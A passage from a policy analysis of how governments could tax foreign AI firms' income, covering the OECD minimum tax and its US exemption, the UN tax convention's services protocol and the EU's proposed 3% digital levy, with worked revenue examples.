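US Treasury officials declared Pillar One dead in a webcast on 19 February 2026, according to Alvarez & Marsal. Kenneth Kies, the assistant secretary for tax policy, did so again in May and said the United States was in no hurry to decide what should replace it, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Has No Timetable for New Plan on Digital Taxes, Treasury Says* (2026). In June, he said that the United States' willingness to discuss digital services taxes did not mean it supported reviving the old negotiations, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026).

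The United States is still open to talks, however. In June 2025, the G7 governments said that settling how the minimum tax treats American firms would help open a dialogue on taxing the digital economy. According to EY, Burch told a European audience in March 2026 that Washington wanted such a dialogue, but that rushing into a revised Pillar One would risk its support. She also repeated that the United States was willing to act against countries with DSTs.

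Other governments want to resume negotiations, though not necessarily on the old plan. Bloomberg Law's *EU Sees Reopened OECD Digital Tax Talks Departing From Old Plan* (2026) reports that Benjamin Angel, the European Commission's director for direct tax, expected a different design. In April, the OECD told the G20, a group of large economies, that leading members of the Inclusive Framework wanted to return to the subject. It planned to review past work and ask how countries' priorities had changed, but set no timetable, according to EY's *OECD releases 'Secretary-General Tax Report' ahead of G20 Finance Ministers* (2026). The United States held the G20 presidency, and the chair's statement after that month's meeting did not mention international tax.

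Five years after agreeing on a formula, the negotiators are still deciding which issues to negotiate. In May, the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 (2026) endorsed further work and asked for an OECD progress report by the end of the year that would identify "a shared understanding of any challenges" the digital economy poses to the tax system. The word "any" allows for the American view that there may be nothing to fix. The Inclusive Framework's members have also asked the OECD to draw up a plan for continuing the work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

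AI may not be part of the discussion. Burch said in June that including it now would be a mistake because it would bog down the talks on existing issues, according to EY. She also questioned whether market countries need broader taxing rights. The effect of leaving AI out would depend on how the rule is designed. A rule based on a group's total profit and the location of its sales, like Amount A, would cover AI firms without mentioning them. A rule based on a list of digital services could leave out chatbot subscriptions and model access sold to developers, as the British and French taxes mostly do.

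## The global minimum tax and the exemption for US firms

Pillar Two, the 15% minimum tax in the OECD's 2021 plan, took effect without a treaty because each government could pass its own version. American groups have been exempt from most of its rules since January 2026, but they still owe the top-up taxes that Ireland and many other countries charge on profits booked within their borders. These taxes bring in billions of euros.

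### How the minimum tax works

The tax applies to groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million in two of the previous four years, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Supporting items* (2026). A group works out its tax rate separately for each country where it operates. If its rate in a country is below 15%, the group owes a top-up tax to make up the difference.

Suppose a group books $100 million of profit in a low-tax country and pays $5 million in tax there. Its rate is 5%, so the top-up is another 10%, or $10 million.

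An allowance for staff and physical assets slightly reduces the tax owed. From 2033, the group can exclude profit equal to 5% of its payroll and 5% of the value of its buildings and equipment in the country (the percentages are higher until then). With a payroll of $20 million and equipment worth $40 million, it would exclude $3 million of profit and owe $9.7 million. A subsidiary that owns patents and employs nobody gets almost no allowance.

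Countries may collect the $10 million in a fixed order:

1. The country where the group booked the profit can charge a domestic top-up tax and keep all of the money.
2. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can collect the money under the income inclusion rule. If that country has no such rule, the right passes to the country of the next holding company down the chain.
3. If none of these countries collects it, other countries where the group operates can share it under the undertaxed profits rule.

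This order gives low-tax countries a strong reason to charge the tax themselves. If a country declined, the group would still pay the same $10 million, but to another government.

The undertaxed profits rule divides the money according to where the group has its staff and physical assets, with equal weight on each. If 60% of the staff and 80% of the assets are in France and the rest are in Poland, France collects $7 million and Poland $3 million. Brazil may have more of the group's customers than either country, but it gets nothing if the group has no staff or assets there.

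### Why a market country gains little

The minimum tax limits how much tax a firm can save by booking profit in a low-tax country, but it does not give a market country the right to tax sales made from abroad.

In the $1 billion example, the American firm books its $300 million of profit in the United States and pays about 14% tax on it. If that were the firm's overall US rate, it would have owed a top-up tax of 1%, or $3 million, under the original rules. Countries where the firm has staff and equipment would have shared that money, and the country where the customers are would still have collected nothing.

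A market country might benefit indirectly if the supplier sells through a local subsidiary. At a local tax rate of 25%, every $100 that the subsidiary pays in licence fees to an untaxed affiliate used to save the group $25 in tax. With a 15% minimum, it saves $10, so the group has less reason to inflate the fees. But an American AI firm's subsidiary can pay the fees to its US parent instead. At a US rate of 14%, that saves $11 per $100 with or without the minimum tax.

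Pillar Two also includes a treaty rule for developing countries, the subject to tax rule. It lets a country tax interest, licence fees and some other payments between related companies if the recipient's country taxes them at less than 9%. If a subsidiary paid $95 million in licence fees to an affiliate taxed at 2%, the subsidiary's country could charge the missing 7%, or $6.65 million. Representatives of 57 jurisdictions supported the treaty at its signing ceremony in September 2024, Regfollower reports. The rule doesn't apply to a customer's payment to an unrelated AI firm, and it would rarely apply to fees sent to the United States, where the rate is higher than 9%.

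### What American groups no longer have to pay

The United States particularly objected to the undertaxed profits rule. Research credits and the low rate on export income can bring an American firm's tax rate at home below 15%. The rule would have let France or South Korea collect the difference on profit the firm earned in California, even though Congress had chosen to tax that profit lightly.

In June 2025, the G7 (2025) accepted that US groups should be fully excluded from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, on both their domestic and foreign profits. It called the removal of Section 899, a proposed extra US tax on some foreign investors, "crucial" to this understanding. The other G7 governments therefore gave up a claim on US profits partly to protect their own investors.

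The 147 members of the Inclusive Framework adopted the plan on 5 January 2026. They called it a "side-by-side" system because American minimum taxes would operate alongside the OECD's. A country qualifies if its own taxes ensure a minimum level of tax on the domestic and foreign profits of its multinational groups, according to the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026). The accounting firm RSM notes that only the United States met the criteria on the day of the agreement, though other countries can apply in 2027 or 2028.

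| Rule | Who collects | American groups from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic top-up tax | The country where the group booked the profit | Must still pay |
| Income inclusion rule | The country of the parent or a holding company below it | Exempt |
| Undertaxed profits rule | Countries with the group's staff and assets | Exempt |

The exemption covers financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2026. American groups still had to apply the full rules for 2024 and 2025, and they must keep filing the information return afterwards, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton.

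*The OECD “Side-by-Side” Package (Pillar 2)* (Martínez, 2026), a working paper for an association of tax administrations in the Americas, calls the arrangement "not a full exemption", mainly because domestic top-up taxes still apply. When Ireland calculates its top-up, it ignores any tax the United States charges on the same Irish profit. The United States has committed to crediting these top-ups on the same terms as other foreign income taxes. Ireland therefore collects first, and the US Treasury may bear part of the cost.

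Other countries can't easily refuse to grant the exemption. The Government of Liechtenstein told its parliament that adopting the new rules was a central condition for keeping its "qualified" status at the OECD. That status helps determine which country's tax applies first (EY, 2025). If a country lost it, another government might collect top-up tax on profits booked there.

The exemption also weakens the reason for a tax haven to charge a domestic top-up tax. If the haven doesn't charge one, an American group with profit there no longer owes the top-up to countries such as France or Poland. The haven can't keep the tax for European groups and waive it for American ones, because the OECD's conditions require it to treat all groups alike. But a haven that hosts mostly American profits might have no top-up tax at all.

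The members have promised to examine this risk in a review by 2029. The review will cover how many countries charge domestic top-up taxes, whether American groups have gained a material competitive advantage, whether profits are moving to low-tax places without a top-up tax, and whether companies have changed their home country to qualify for the exemption. The members say they will address any substantial problem, but they haven't agreed on a remedy. Because the Inclusive Framework works by consensus, the United States could probably block any change it disliked.

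### Whether American minimum taxes are comparable

The US government argues that US multinationals already pay minimum taxes at home. One taxes their foreign profits at 12.6% from 2026. The other is a 15% tax on the profits that companies report to shareholders, but it covers only those whose profits average more than $1 billion a year.

Critics object to the lower rate on foreign profits and, more importantly, to the way the United States averages those profits across countries. An American group might earn $100 million in a haven that charges no tax and $100 million in Germany, where it pays $30 million of tax. Under the OECD's method, the German tax doesn't reduce what is due on the haven profit, so the group owes a top-up of $15 million. The United States instead taxes the combined $200 million at 12.6%, which comes to $25.2 million, and credits 90% of the German tax, or $27 million,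 so the group owes nothing more.

A group with profits in high-tax countries can therefore still gain from moving some of its income to a haven. If all of its foreign profit were in the haven, the United States would collect $12.6 million on each $100 million, fairly close to the $15 million due under the OECD minimum.

The American tax is stricter in one way, since it no longer has an allowance for physical assets abroad. It also came first, as Congress passed the original version in 2017. But neither point resolves the objection about averaging, which is more serious because most large technology groups earn some profit in high-tax countries. Regfollower reports that critics also complain more broadly that the agreement exempts powerful multinationals and locks in billions of dollars of lost revenue.

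How much revenue the exemption loses depends on where American groups book their profit. If they book it in a country with a domestic top-up tax, that country collects as much as before. If they book it in a country without one, other governments now collect nothing on it, when they could otherwise have collected up to $15 million on each $100 million.

### Adoption and revenue

By May 2026, 50 jurisdictions had a domestic top-up tax that met the OECD's conditions and 44 had a qualified income inclusion rule, according to the OECD's *Global minimum tax* (2026). Thirty-seven had at least one of the two in force for 2024. Kenya, which refused to join the 2021 agreement, was among the latest jurisdictions whose domestic tax qualified, along with the Bahamas, Kuwait and Oman. Only about a third of the Inclusive Framework's members have a qualifying domestic tax, but they include many of the places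 where multinationals book the most profit.

In January 2024, the OECD estimated that the minimum tax would raise $155–192 billion a year worldwide. That estimate predates the exemption and includes American groups, so the actual total will probably be lower. National figures are a better guide to what has happened since.

Ireland has gained a lot despite the exemption. It kept its 12.5% rate for smaller firms and charges large groups a domestic top-up to 15%. In 2026, its finance department expected the top-up to raise €3.2 billion that year, or nearly €600 per resident. Simon Harris, the finance minister, said in December that it would raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). The 2027 figure presumably includes some one-off payments.

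The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council estimates that the minimum tax affects about 1,000 groups in Ireland, roughly half of them American. The American groups paid about €19.7 billion in Irish corporation tax in the year to June 2024, about 90% of the total paid by all affected groups. Most of Ireland's extra revenue must therefore come from groups that are exempt from the rest of the minimum tax.

The new revenue also makes Ireland more dependent on these firms. Corporation tax had already grown from 11% of Irish tax revenue in 2014 to 29% in 2024 (Cronin, 2025, *More Revenue and More Concentration*). The council considers about 61% of the new revenue "excess", meaning that Irish economic activity can't explain it, and would count on only €1.3 billion of the €3.2 billion to last.

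Very little of this comes from the AI laboratories. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had accumulated €0.44 million of profit by the end of 2024. An extra 2.5% tax on that would be €11,000, and an exemption for very small operations might reduce it to zero.

**Singapore**'s ordinary rate is 17%, but its incentives have let many multinationals pay 5% or 10%. It introduced a domestic top-up tax in January 2025. Gidron and colleagues estimate that multinationals shifted $132 billion in profits there in 2023. If those groups had been paying 10% on all of it, a top-up to 15% would raise up to $6.6 billion a year. The real amount will depend on the allowance, how many of the groups are large enough to be covered, and whether they stay.

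Even Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda, which are known for charging no corporate tax, expect large windfalls from the minimum tax, according to a Financial Times report discussed in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026). Some feared that multinationals would leave if these islands taxed them. If few leave, the tax will have reduced the gains from profit shifting while letting the havens keep much of the revenue.

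The minimum tax can be much harder for a developing country such as Indonesia, which has used long tax holidays to attract investors. Its ordinary rate is 22%, so a full holiday on $100 million of profit used to save a company $22 million. With the minimum tax, it saves about $7 million. Indonesia can collect the other $15 million itself, which is better than leaving it to the investor's home country.

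But the government first has to find the companies and get them to file. In June 2026, Indonesia issued rules on registration, reporting and enforcement (Cakra and Nugroho, 2026, *Indonesia introduces administrative framework for global minimum tax*). By late October, the tax office had identified 22,662 taxpayers that appeared to be covered, and only 25% had complied, according to CNN Indonesia's *DJP Catat 22 Ribu Wajib Pajak Masuk Cakupan Pajak Minimum Global* (2026). The tax may raise much less revenue than one might expect from these numbers, because a company that pays the full 22% normally owes no top-up.

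The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) presents the January agreement as protecting developing countries' "first taxing rights over income generated in their jurisdictions". This is true of income from a factory on a tax holiday in Java, but the agreement doesn't help these countries tax a subscription sold from San Francisco.

### Credits and subsidies that replace low rates

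A government that can no longer compete with a 5% tax rate can charge 15% and give money back through a refundable credit, which it pays in cash if the company owes too little tax to use it. The minimum tax permits this if the company can receive the money within four years, because the rules then treat the credit as extra income instead of a tax cut.

The table shows a group that earns $100 million, owes $15 million in tax and receives a credit of $10 million.

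| | Ordinary credit | Refundable credit |
|---|---|---|
| Profit under the minimum tax rules | $100 million | $110 million |
| Tax under the minimum tax rules | $5 million | $15 million |
| Tax rate | 5% | 13.6% |
| Top-up tax, before the allowance | $10 million | $1.5 million |
| What the group keeps of the credit | Nothing | $8.5 million |

With the refundable credit, the group pays a net $6.5 million on its original $100 million, far below the minimum rate. The rules treat refundable credits this way because governments can also pay companies grants, which a tax agreement can hardly prevent. But this leaves governments plenty of room to compete. Singapore has introduced a refundable credit worth up to 50% of certain investment costs, and Ireland raised its research credit from 30% to 35% in its budget for 2026.

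The January agreement also lets groups count some ordinary tax credits as tax paid. The credit must depend on how much a company spends or on how many physical goods it produces. The main cap is 5.5% of either the group's payroll in the country or the yearly depreciation of its physical assets there, whichever is higher. The US research credit qualifies, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Pillar Two Side by Side Package Released* (2026). This mainly helps foreign groups with American operations, since American groups are exempt from the rules that would have cancelled the credit.

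The cap is generous for data centres because servers depreciate quickly. A group whose servers and buildings in a country depreciate by $5 billion a year can receive up to $275 million a year in qualifying credits without a top-up tax offsetting them. For a software office with a payroll of $20 million, the limit is only $1.1 million.

This kind of competition is better than competition for paper profits, since a company must usually hire people or buy equipment to get the credit. But it favours rich countries, because a refundable credit may require the government to pay a company that owes no tax, while a tax holiday requires no money up front. The new allowance for ordinary credits doesn't cover tax holidays, because a holiday's value depends on profit rather than on spending or production.

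### China's position

China supported the 2021 agreement but does not appear to have passed a law applying the minimum tax on the mainland. Hong Kong has had one since January 2025. China's ordinary corporate rate is 25%, but approved high-technology firms pay 15% and can deduct twice what they spend on research, so their tax can fall well below 15% of their profit.

Chinese groups were not exempt when the side-by-side system began. A European country could therefore use the undertaxed profits rule to collect tax from a Chinese AI firm's local subsidiary, but no longer from an American competitor's. China could seek the narrower exemption that the January agreement offers to countries whose taxes meet only the domestic part of the test. That would protect a Chinese group's profits in China from the undertaxed profits rule, but not its profits in tax havens. China's tax breaks for technology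 firms might make it hard to qualify.

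## Collective action through the United Nations and the European Union

The OECD's two-part plan gave market countries almost no new right to tax foreign AI firms, and a country that acts alone risks American tariffs. Two groups of governments are trying to act together instead. Members of the United Nations (UN) are negotiating a treaty that would let countries tax services sold to them from abroad, and European Union (EU) leaders are considering a 3% levy on large digital firms. Neither had become law by 6 December 2026. The UN can adopt its treaty without American consent, but the treaty would bind only the countries that join it. The EU levy would apply in all 27 member states, though any one of them can block it.

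### How the UN talks began

Many developing countries felt they had little influence over tax rules written at the OECD. At the UN, every country has one vote. In 2022, Nigeria, on behalf of the UN's African members (the African Group), proposed that the UN take up international tax. In November 2023, countries voted 125 to 48 to start work on a tax convention. China and India voted in favour, while the United States, Britain, Japan and every EU member voted against. In December 2024, the General Assembly approved the convention's terms of reference by 119 votes to 9, and the EU's members abstained.

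A UN committee is negotiating a framework convention, which would contain general commitments, and two protocols with detailed rules, one on income from cross-border services and the other on tax disputes. The committee has three years and nine sessions to finish, according to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026). Its sixth session began in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and was due to end on 10 December. After three more sessions in 2027, the committee is supposed to send the texts to the General Assembly that September.

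The committee tries to reach a consensus but can vote if it can't reach one. Under rules agreed in February 2025, a simple majority can approve the convention, while a protocol needs two-thirds. Abstentions don't count, so a vote like the one in December 2024 would easily be enough to approve both. Rich countries therefore can't block the texts if developing countries vote together, though they can decline to sign them.

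In August 2026, delegates worked from complete drafts of all three texts for the first time, according to PwC's *UN tax negotiations move from concepts to treaty text* (2026). Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) called this an important procedural gain for African governments but not a breakthrough on substance. A revised draft of the convention followed on 16 November but still left several of the most important questions open, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*. Even if the General Assembly adopts the texts on time, countries must then ratify them, so no country is likely to collect tax under them before 2029.

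One of those questions is what gives a country the right to tax. The UN's *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2026), from January, gave the right to countries where "value is created, markets are located, revenues are generated or economic activities take place". The word "or" means that having customers in a country is enough, whereas "and" would also require the firm to do some of its work there. The South Centre, a research organisation run by developing countries, argued for "or" in *SC Inputs on Workstream I* (2026).

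### What a market country could tax

The draft protocol on services, published on 20 July 2026, sets out the details. *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services*, by the tax and development research centre ICTD, explains that a foreign firm would no longer need a permanent establishment in a country for that country to tax its income from services.

| Type of income | When a country could tax it | AI example |
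|---|---|---|
| Automated digital services | The payer or the users are there, or user data comes from there | A chatbot subscription |
| Other services | The payer or the consumer is there, someone performs the work there, or the buyer deducts the cost there | Consultants who set up an AI system for a bank |

Insurance premiums have separate rules, and the protocol leaves out transport.

These examples are based on an interpretation of the draft, which doesn't yet define all of its key terms. But a version from May listed cloud computing, search, advertising, social media and online marketplaces, according to The Next Web's *UN draft protocol would expand nations’ right to tax tech giants*. Selling developers access to a model looks much like cloud computing. A chatbot subscription is probably an automated digital service, and if it isn't, it should still fall within the general category.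 The protocol would therefore cover most of the AI revenue that the British and French digital services taxes (DSTs) miss.

A country could tax the gross payment, up to a maximum rate, unless the firm chose to pay tax on its net profit at the country's ordinary rate. The country's portion of that profit would be a "reasonable allocation" that takes account of how much of the firm's revenue comes from there. The draft leaves the maximum rate blank, and it isn't clear whether all the members would agree on one rate or each pair of countries would negotiate its own.

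The phrase "reasonable allocation" could mean very different amounts. Under one reading, a country with 2% of the firm's sales may tax 2% of the firm's profit. The UN's existing model treaty lets the country tax only 30% of that amount. The table applies both methods to the earlier example, in which a country buys $1 billion of AI services a year and taxes profit at 20%, and assumes a 3% tax on gross payments.

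| Firm's profit margin | Tax on gross payments | Tax on profit, divided by sales | Tax on profit, with the 30% formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30 million | $100 million | $30 million |
| 30% | $30 million | $60 million | $18 million |
| 10% | $30 million | $20 million | $6 million |
| Loss | $30 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Since the firm chooses how it is taxed, the country would normally get the smaller amount. At a 30% margin, it would collect $30 million if all the profit were allocated by sales and $18 million under the 30% formula. Both are more than the $10 million it would have received under Amount A. A loss-making firm like OpenAI would choose to be taxed on its profit and owe nothing.

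ICTD points out two weaknesses that could reduce these amounts further. The first is that the draft lets a country tax the income a firm's employees generate there, so a firm might send a few people and argue that it owes no other tax. If those employees generated $500,000 of profit, the tax would be $100,000.

The draft also uses the profit of the company that sells the service, not that of the whole group. Suppose an Irish subsidiary sold the $1 billion of services, paid most of the money to its American parent in licence fees and kept a 2% margin. Its profit would be $20 million, and the tax would be at most $4 million. Amount A avoided this problem by starting from the group's total profit.

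Two countries could also claim the same income. If a bank's head office in Lagos pays for AI that its staff use in Accra, Nigeria could tax the payment because the payer is there, and Ghana could tax it because the users are there. *Nations Concerned By Nexus For Service Fees In UN Tax Pact* (Pinner, 2026) reports that some governments raised this concern in August. The negotiators can probably fix all of these problems if they want to, since the OECD has already written detailed rules for locating sales.

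### National positions

African governments want the right to tax companies where payments and "market engagement" take place, which Human Rights Watch says could include digital subscriptions and social media advertisements. They generally prefer a withholding tax on the gross payment, which a small tax office can check through a bank or card company.

They also don't want the OECD's existing rules to limit the new treaty. In Nairobi, Nigeria, speaking for the African Group, said the committee's mandate was to consider existing work rather than build on it, according to *UN tax convention* (2025), a page of updates on the talks by the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group.

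**The EU** asked in Nairobi for a convention that complements existing agreements, for optional protocols, and for the body that will run the treaty to decide by broad consensus. The South Centre wants that body to decide by simple majority. The EU also said that a country should have to change its existing commitments only if it explicitly agrees to. Ireland spoke for all 27 members because it holds the rotating presidency of the EU's Council until the end of December.

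Some European governments want to go further and choose which of their bilateral treaties the protocol affects. In a UN transcript, Liechtenstein's delegate supports such a system and warns that a tax on gross income could ignore the costs of providing a service. That is a fair objection to a high rate, though the option to pay tax on profit instead would resolve much of the problem. The demand to choose treaty by treaty is more damaging to the protocol, because France could join and still exclude its treaties with the African countries that most want the change.

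India usually sides with the African Group. In Nairobi, it proposed defining harmful tax practices partly as those that "erode the tax base of another jurisdiction", and countries from several regions supported the proposal. But India also exports a lot of software and office services, so a protocol that let it tax American AI firms could also let other members tax Indian exporters.

**China** voted for the talks in 2023 and 2024, but its interest in the services protocol is also mixed. It would lose hardly any revenue under the protocol now. If Chinese firms' foreign sales grow, it will have more reason to side with the countries where the taxed firms are based.

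*Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations*, from the Canadian-based think tank IISD, reports that governments appear to agree that the protocol should cover digital services taxes (DSTs), which ordinary tax treaties mostly leave out. A country that joined might then have to keep its DST on firms from other member countries at or below the protocol's maximum rates.

### A treaty without the United States

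The United States walked out on 3 February 2025, the first day of the committee's organisational session. Its delegate said the convention's goals conflicted with American priorities and invited other countries to leave as well, but none did that day.

The absence of the United States matters because a treaty can't take away the rights of a country that hasn't joined it. If the country in the example joined the UN protocol and the United States didn't, their existing tax treaty would still protect the American firm, and the country would collect none of the amounts in the table.

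A country with a US tax treaty could ask the United States to renegotiate it or could end it, usually with at least six months' notice. Ending it would be costly for a country whose residents own American shares, because the US tax on their dividends would typically rise from 15% to 30%. Some governments want the UN tax convention to oblige its members to renegotiate tax treaties that conflict with it, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. This obligation would bind the country that asks for new terms, but the United States could still refuse.

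How much this matters depends on how many treaties a country has. ICTD calculates that tax treaties cover 81% of the world's cross-border services imports, but only 11% of low-income countries' imports of these services. Existing treaties are therefore a serious obstacle for countries like Indonesia and Mexico, but a minor one for most of the poorest countries. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have no income tax treaty with the United States, so they may already tax American AI firms under their own laws.

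Kenya has raised little by taxing digital services. According to Human Rights Watch, its 1.5% digital tax raised only $5 million in 2024. Kenya replaced it that December with a levy of effectively 3% on foreign providers' gross digital revenue. Together, the two taxes raised $12 million in a fiscal year, or about 20 cents per Kenyan. Revenue is low partly because Kenyans don't spend much on foreign digital services, and partly because Kenya has trouble collecting from firms that have no assets there. A UN protocol would not increase that spending. The convention might help with collection, because it also contains commitments to exchange information and assist other countries' tax offices, but Kenya would need that help mostly from the United States.

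The protocol could still change domestic laws by giving governments a ready-made tax with common definitions. A firm would also find it easier to comply with one design in 40 countries than with 40 designs. The OECD's minimum tax spread this way, and American groups pay top-up taxes abroad even though Congress never adopted it. This comparison makes the UN protocol look more promising than it is, though, because those groups had already booked profit in the countries that now tax it.

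The protocol might also reach some American firms, since many bill foreign customers through subsidiaries in Ireland or Singapore. If Ireland joined and agreed to apply the protocol to its treaty with Pakistan, for example, Pakistan could tax what an Irish subsidiary earned from Pakistani customers. But Ireland is insisting that such changes be voluntary, and the company could start billing Pakistani customers from California instead, where the US treaty with Pakistan would protect it.

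Under the protocol, a member country would also give its own firms a credit for the tax they paid to a market country. Most countries that are large exporters of services don't grant this credit for services provided remotely, according to ICTD, and the credit would make firms less likely to pass the tax on to local customers. A British AI firm would get the credit if Britain joined, but an American firm could not rely on it and would have more reason to raise its prices.

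### The EU's earlier plans

The EU tried to tax digital firms before most of its members did. In March 2018, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, made two proposals. The more ambitious one would have treated a firm as having a taxable permanent establishment in any member country where it earned more than €7 million from digital services in a year, had more than 100,000 users, or signed more than 3,000 business contracts. That test would have covered an AI laboratory with no European office. But the proposal would not have overridden tax treaties with countries outside the EU, so American firms would mostly have escaped it until governments renegotiated those treaties.

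The other proposal was a 3% tax on revenue from advertising, intermediation and the sale of user data, meant to last only until the permanent reform. EU tax laws need every member's agreement, so opposition from Ireland, Sweden and Denmark was enough to stop it. France and Germany tried to save a version that covered only advertising, but finance ministers gave up in March 2019. *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* (Kitson, 2026) explains that the Commission shelved the plan to make way for the OECD talks. France passed its own tax in July 2019, and the others followed.

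In July 2025, the European Commission proposed an annual charge, known as CORE, to help pay for the EU's 2028–2034 budget. All companies operating in the EU with net turnover above €100 million would have paid between €100,000 and €750,000, depending on their size. The charge would have covered AI firms, but a company with €100 billion of turnover would have paid the same €750,000 as one with €1 billion.

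European businesses hated this plan, and the German government opposed it. Christoph Trautvetter of the Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit, a German group that campaigns for fairer taxes, said it was badly designed and rightly had no chance (Rudl, 2026, *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann*). Rudl adds that the Commission did not dare to propose a digital tax at the time. The trade deal it was negotiating with the United States that summer was presumably part of the reason.

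### António Costa's 3% levy

On 21 November 2026, European Council president António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, proposed dropping CORE and bringing back the digital tax. Under his draft, firms would pay 3% of their net turnover from online advertising, digital intermediation services such as marketplaces, and user data. The tax would apply to firms with more than €750 million in worldwide turnover and at least €50 million from digital activities in the EU, according to The Express Tribune's *EU proposes tax on Big Tech to boost budget* (2026).

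Costa's document does not separately estimate the levy's revenue, but Rudl reports €5 billion a year. *Digital Services Tax* (Peters, 2026), a press release by the industry association CCIA, gives a projection of €5.9 billion, or about $6.5 billion. That is nearly three times what the Austrian, French, Italian and Spanish taxes raised in 2025, but under 3% of the proposed EU budget. The money would go to the EU and reduce what national governments have to contribute.

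The single EU-wide threshold would help small countries. If Estonia copied the French threshold of €25 million, a firm that earns €2 million from advertising in Estonia would fall far below it. Under the EU threshold, that revenue would count if the firm earned €50 million across the EU. But Peters notes that the proposal does not stop countries from keeping their national taxes. An advertising platform could then owe 8% in Austria, with 5% going to the Austrian government and 3% to the EU.

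Like the French tax, the levy covers advertising but not AI subscriptions or access sold to developers. An AI laboratory that earned €1 billion a year from European subscribers and €100 million from advertisements shown to other users would owe €3 million, less than 0.3% of its European revenue. If the 3% rate applied to all of that revenue, it would owe €33 million. The tax base dates from 2018, and governments that want to tax AI would have to add subscriptions and developer access when they write the law.

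### The November summit and the opponents

EU leaders discussed the proposal in Brussels on 26 November but did not agree on the budget or the new sources of revenue, according to B.T.'s *Costa tror fortsat på budgetaftale efter dybt splittet EU-topmøde* (2026). Most of the argument was about spending. Denmark and six other countries that wanted a smaller budget didn't want to attend a second round of small-group talks, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, left early because he considered the cuts too small.

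The digital levy drew more support than the budget as a whole. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said afterwards that it had gathered "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). She may be overstating the support because she needs the revenue. But Kitson also lists France, Italy, Spain and Denmark as supporters of digital taxation, although Denmark opposed the 2018 plan, and reports that Germany, which long resisted a digital tax, is now open to the idea.

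Sweden, Malta, the Netherlands and Ireland remain reluctant to support the levy. Ireland has been the most outspoken. Its prime minister, Micheál Martin, argues that the levy would harm Europe's competitiveness, and on 2 December the Irish government called the tax "self-defeating" and promised to oppose it, as Euronews' *EU budget talks* (2026) reports. Ireland's tax receipts from American technology firms explain much of its position.

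The US State Department rejects any EU-wide digital services tax as unfair to American companies and harmful to consumers. Costa insists that the levy is "in no way directed against any particular company or country". Peters disagrees because of its high thresholds, but says it would also hit many European retailers and media groups that sell advertising. The claim that the levy discriminates against American companies weakens as European firms pay more of it.

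As of 4 December, the levy was still a proposal under negotiation. EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026) reports that leaders were due to return to the budget later in the month and hoped for a political deal by the end of the year. A deal wouldn't create the tax. In his text, Costa asks the EU's institutions to work on a directive, a law that every member must put into effect, and to agree on it in 2027 if possible. All 27 governments would have to approve it. Sending the money to the EU budget would need another unanimous decision, which each country would then have to ratify under its own constitution.

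### Whether numbers bring bargaining power

The EU is harder to punish than Canada or Costa Rica, though perhaps not by as much as its size suggests. The United States bought about $606 billion of EU goods in 2024, so a tariff of just over 1% on those goods would raise as much as the levy is expected to. But the EU can also retaliate under a 2023 law against economic coercion, which lets it restrict another country's services, investments and access to public contracts. A qualified majority, normally 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population, can decide that coercion has taken place. The EU can therefore retaliate without unanimity if the United States punishes it for taxing Google, although it needs unanimity to introduce the tax.

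Trump's June 2026 threat of a 100% tariff has not so far stopped the EU from pursuing the levy, which has gained support since then. Rudl reports that Siegfried Mureșan, one of the European Parliament's budget negotiators, thinks American trade threats became less likely after Trump's party did badly in the November midterm elections. That may be too optimistic, because the president can impose tariffs under Section 301 without a new law from Congress and may find trade disputes more attractive after losing support at home.

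The costs of retaliation would also fall unevenly. Ireland has about 1% of the EU's people but supplied around 17% of the goods that the United States bought from the EU in 2024, many of them medicines. It could bear a large part of a tariff even though it would receive only a small part of the benefit from the levy. The United States can make the burden more uneven by targeting particular countries' products, as it did when it threatened tariffs on French handbags and cosmetics. Where the EU decides by unanimity, a member that is highly exposed to retaliation could block the levy.

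Governments sometimes drop a veto in exchange for concessions. Hungary blocked the EU's directive on the global minimum tax for half of 2022, then dropped its objection in December as part of a bargain that also involved its EU funding. A seven-year budget includes many things that could be offered to Ireland or Malta, so this is a better time for the levy than 2018 was. But it also lets every other member demand something in exchange for its vote.

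If EU members can't agree unanimously, nine or more of them can adopt a common tax under a procedure called enhanced cooperation. France, Italy, Spain and Germany together have well over half of the EU's population, so a levy adopted by a group that included them would still reach most of the revenue. However, eleven countries got permission in 2013 to create a joint tax on financial transactions under this procedure, and they have never agreed on one.

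## Which taxes would reach foreign AI income

A country has to decide what to tax, whether it acts alone or through the EU or the UN. The choice matters most if AI replaces local workers, because the government then loses the tax on their wages while part of the money that used to pay them goes abroad. A tax on what customers pay can reach that money, but taxes on local profits or on servers mostly can't. Even a well-chosen AI tax would probably replace only a small part of the lost wage tax.

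### From local wages to foreign fees

Most rich countries tax work more heavily than profit. In the average OECD country, income tax and social security contributions take 34.9% of the cost of employing someone, while the corporate tax rate is 20.2%, according to *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, a proposal from Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on AI's economic effects. Companies also pay corporate tax only on what is left after their costs, which include fees paid to foreign AI suppliers.

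Suppose an employee costs a firm $100,000 a year, of which the government collects $34,900. The firm replaces the employee with a foreign AI service, and the employee finds no other work. The government's loss depends on the price of the service:

| Yearly fee paid abroad | Rise in the firm's profit | Tax on that profit | Government's net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
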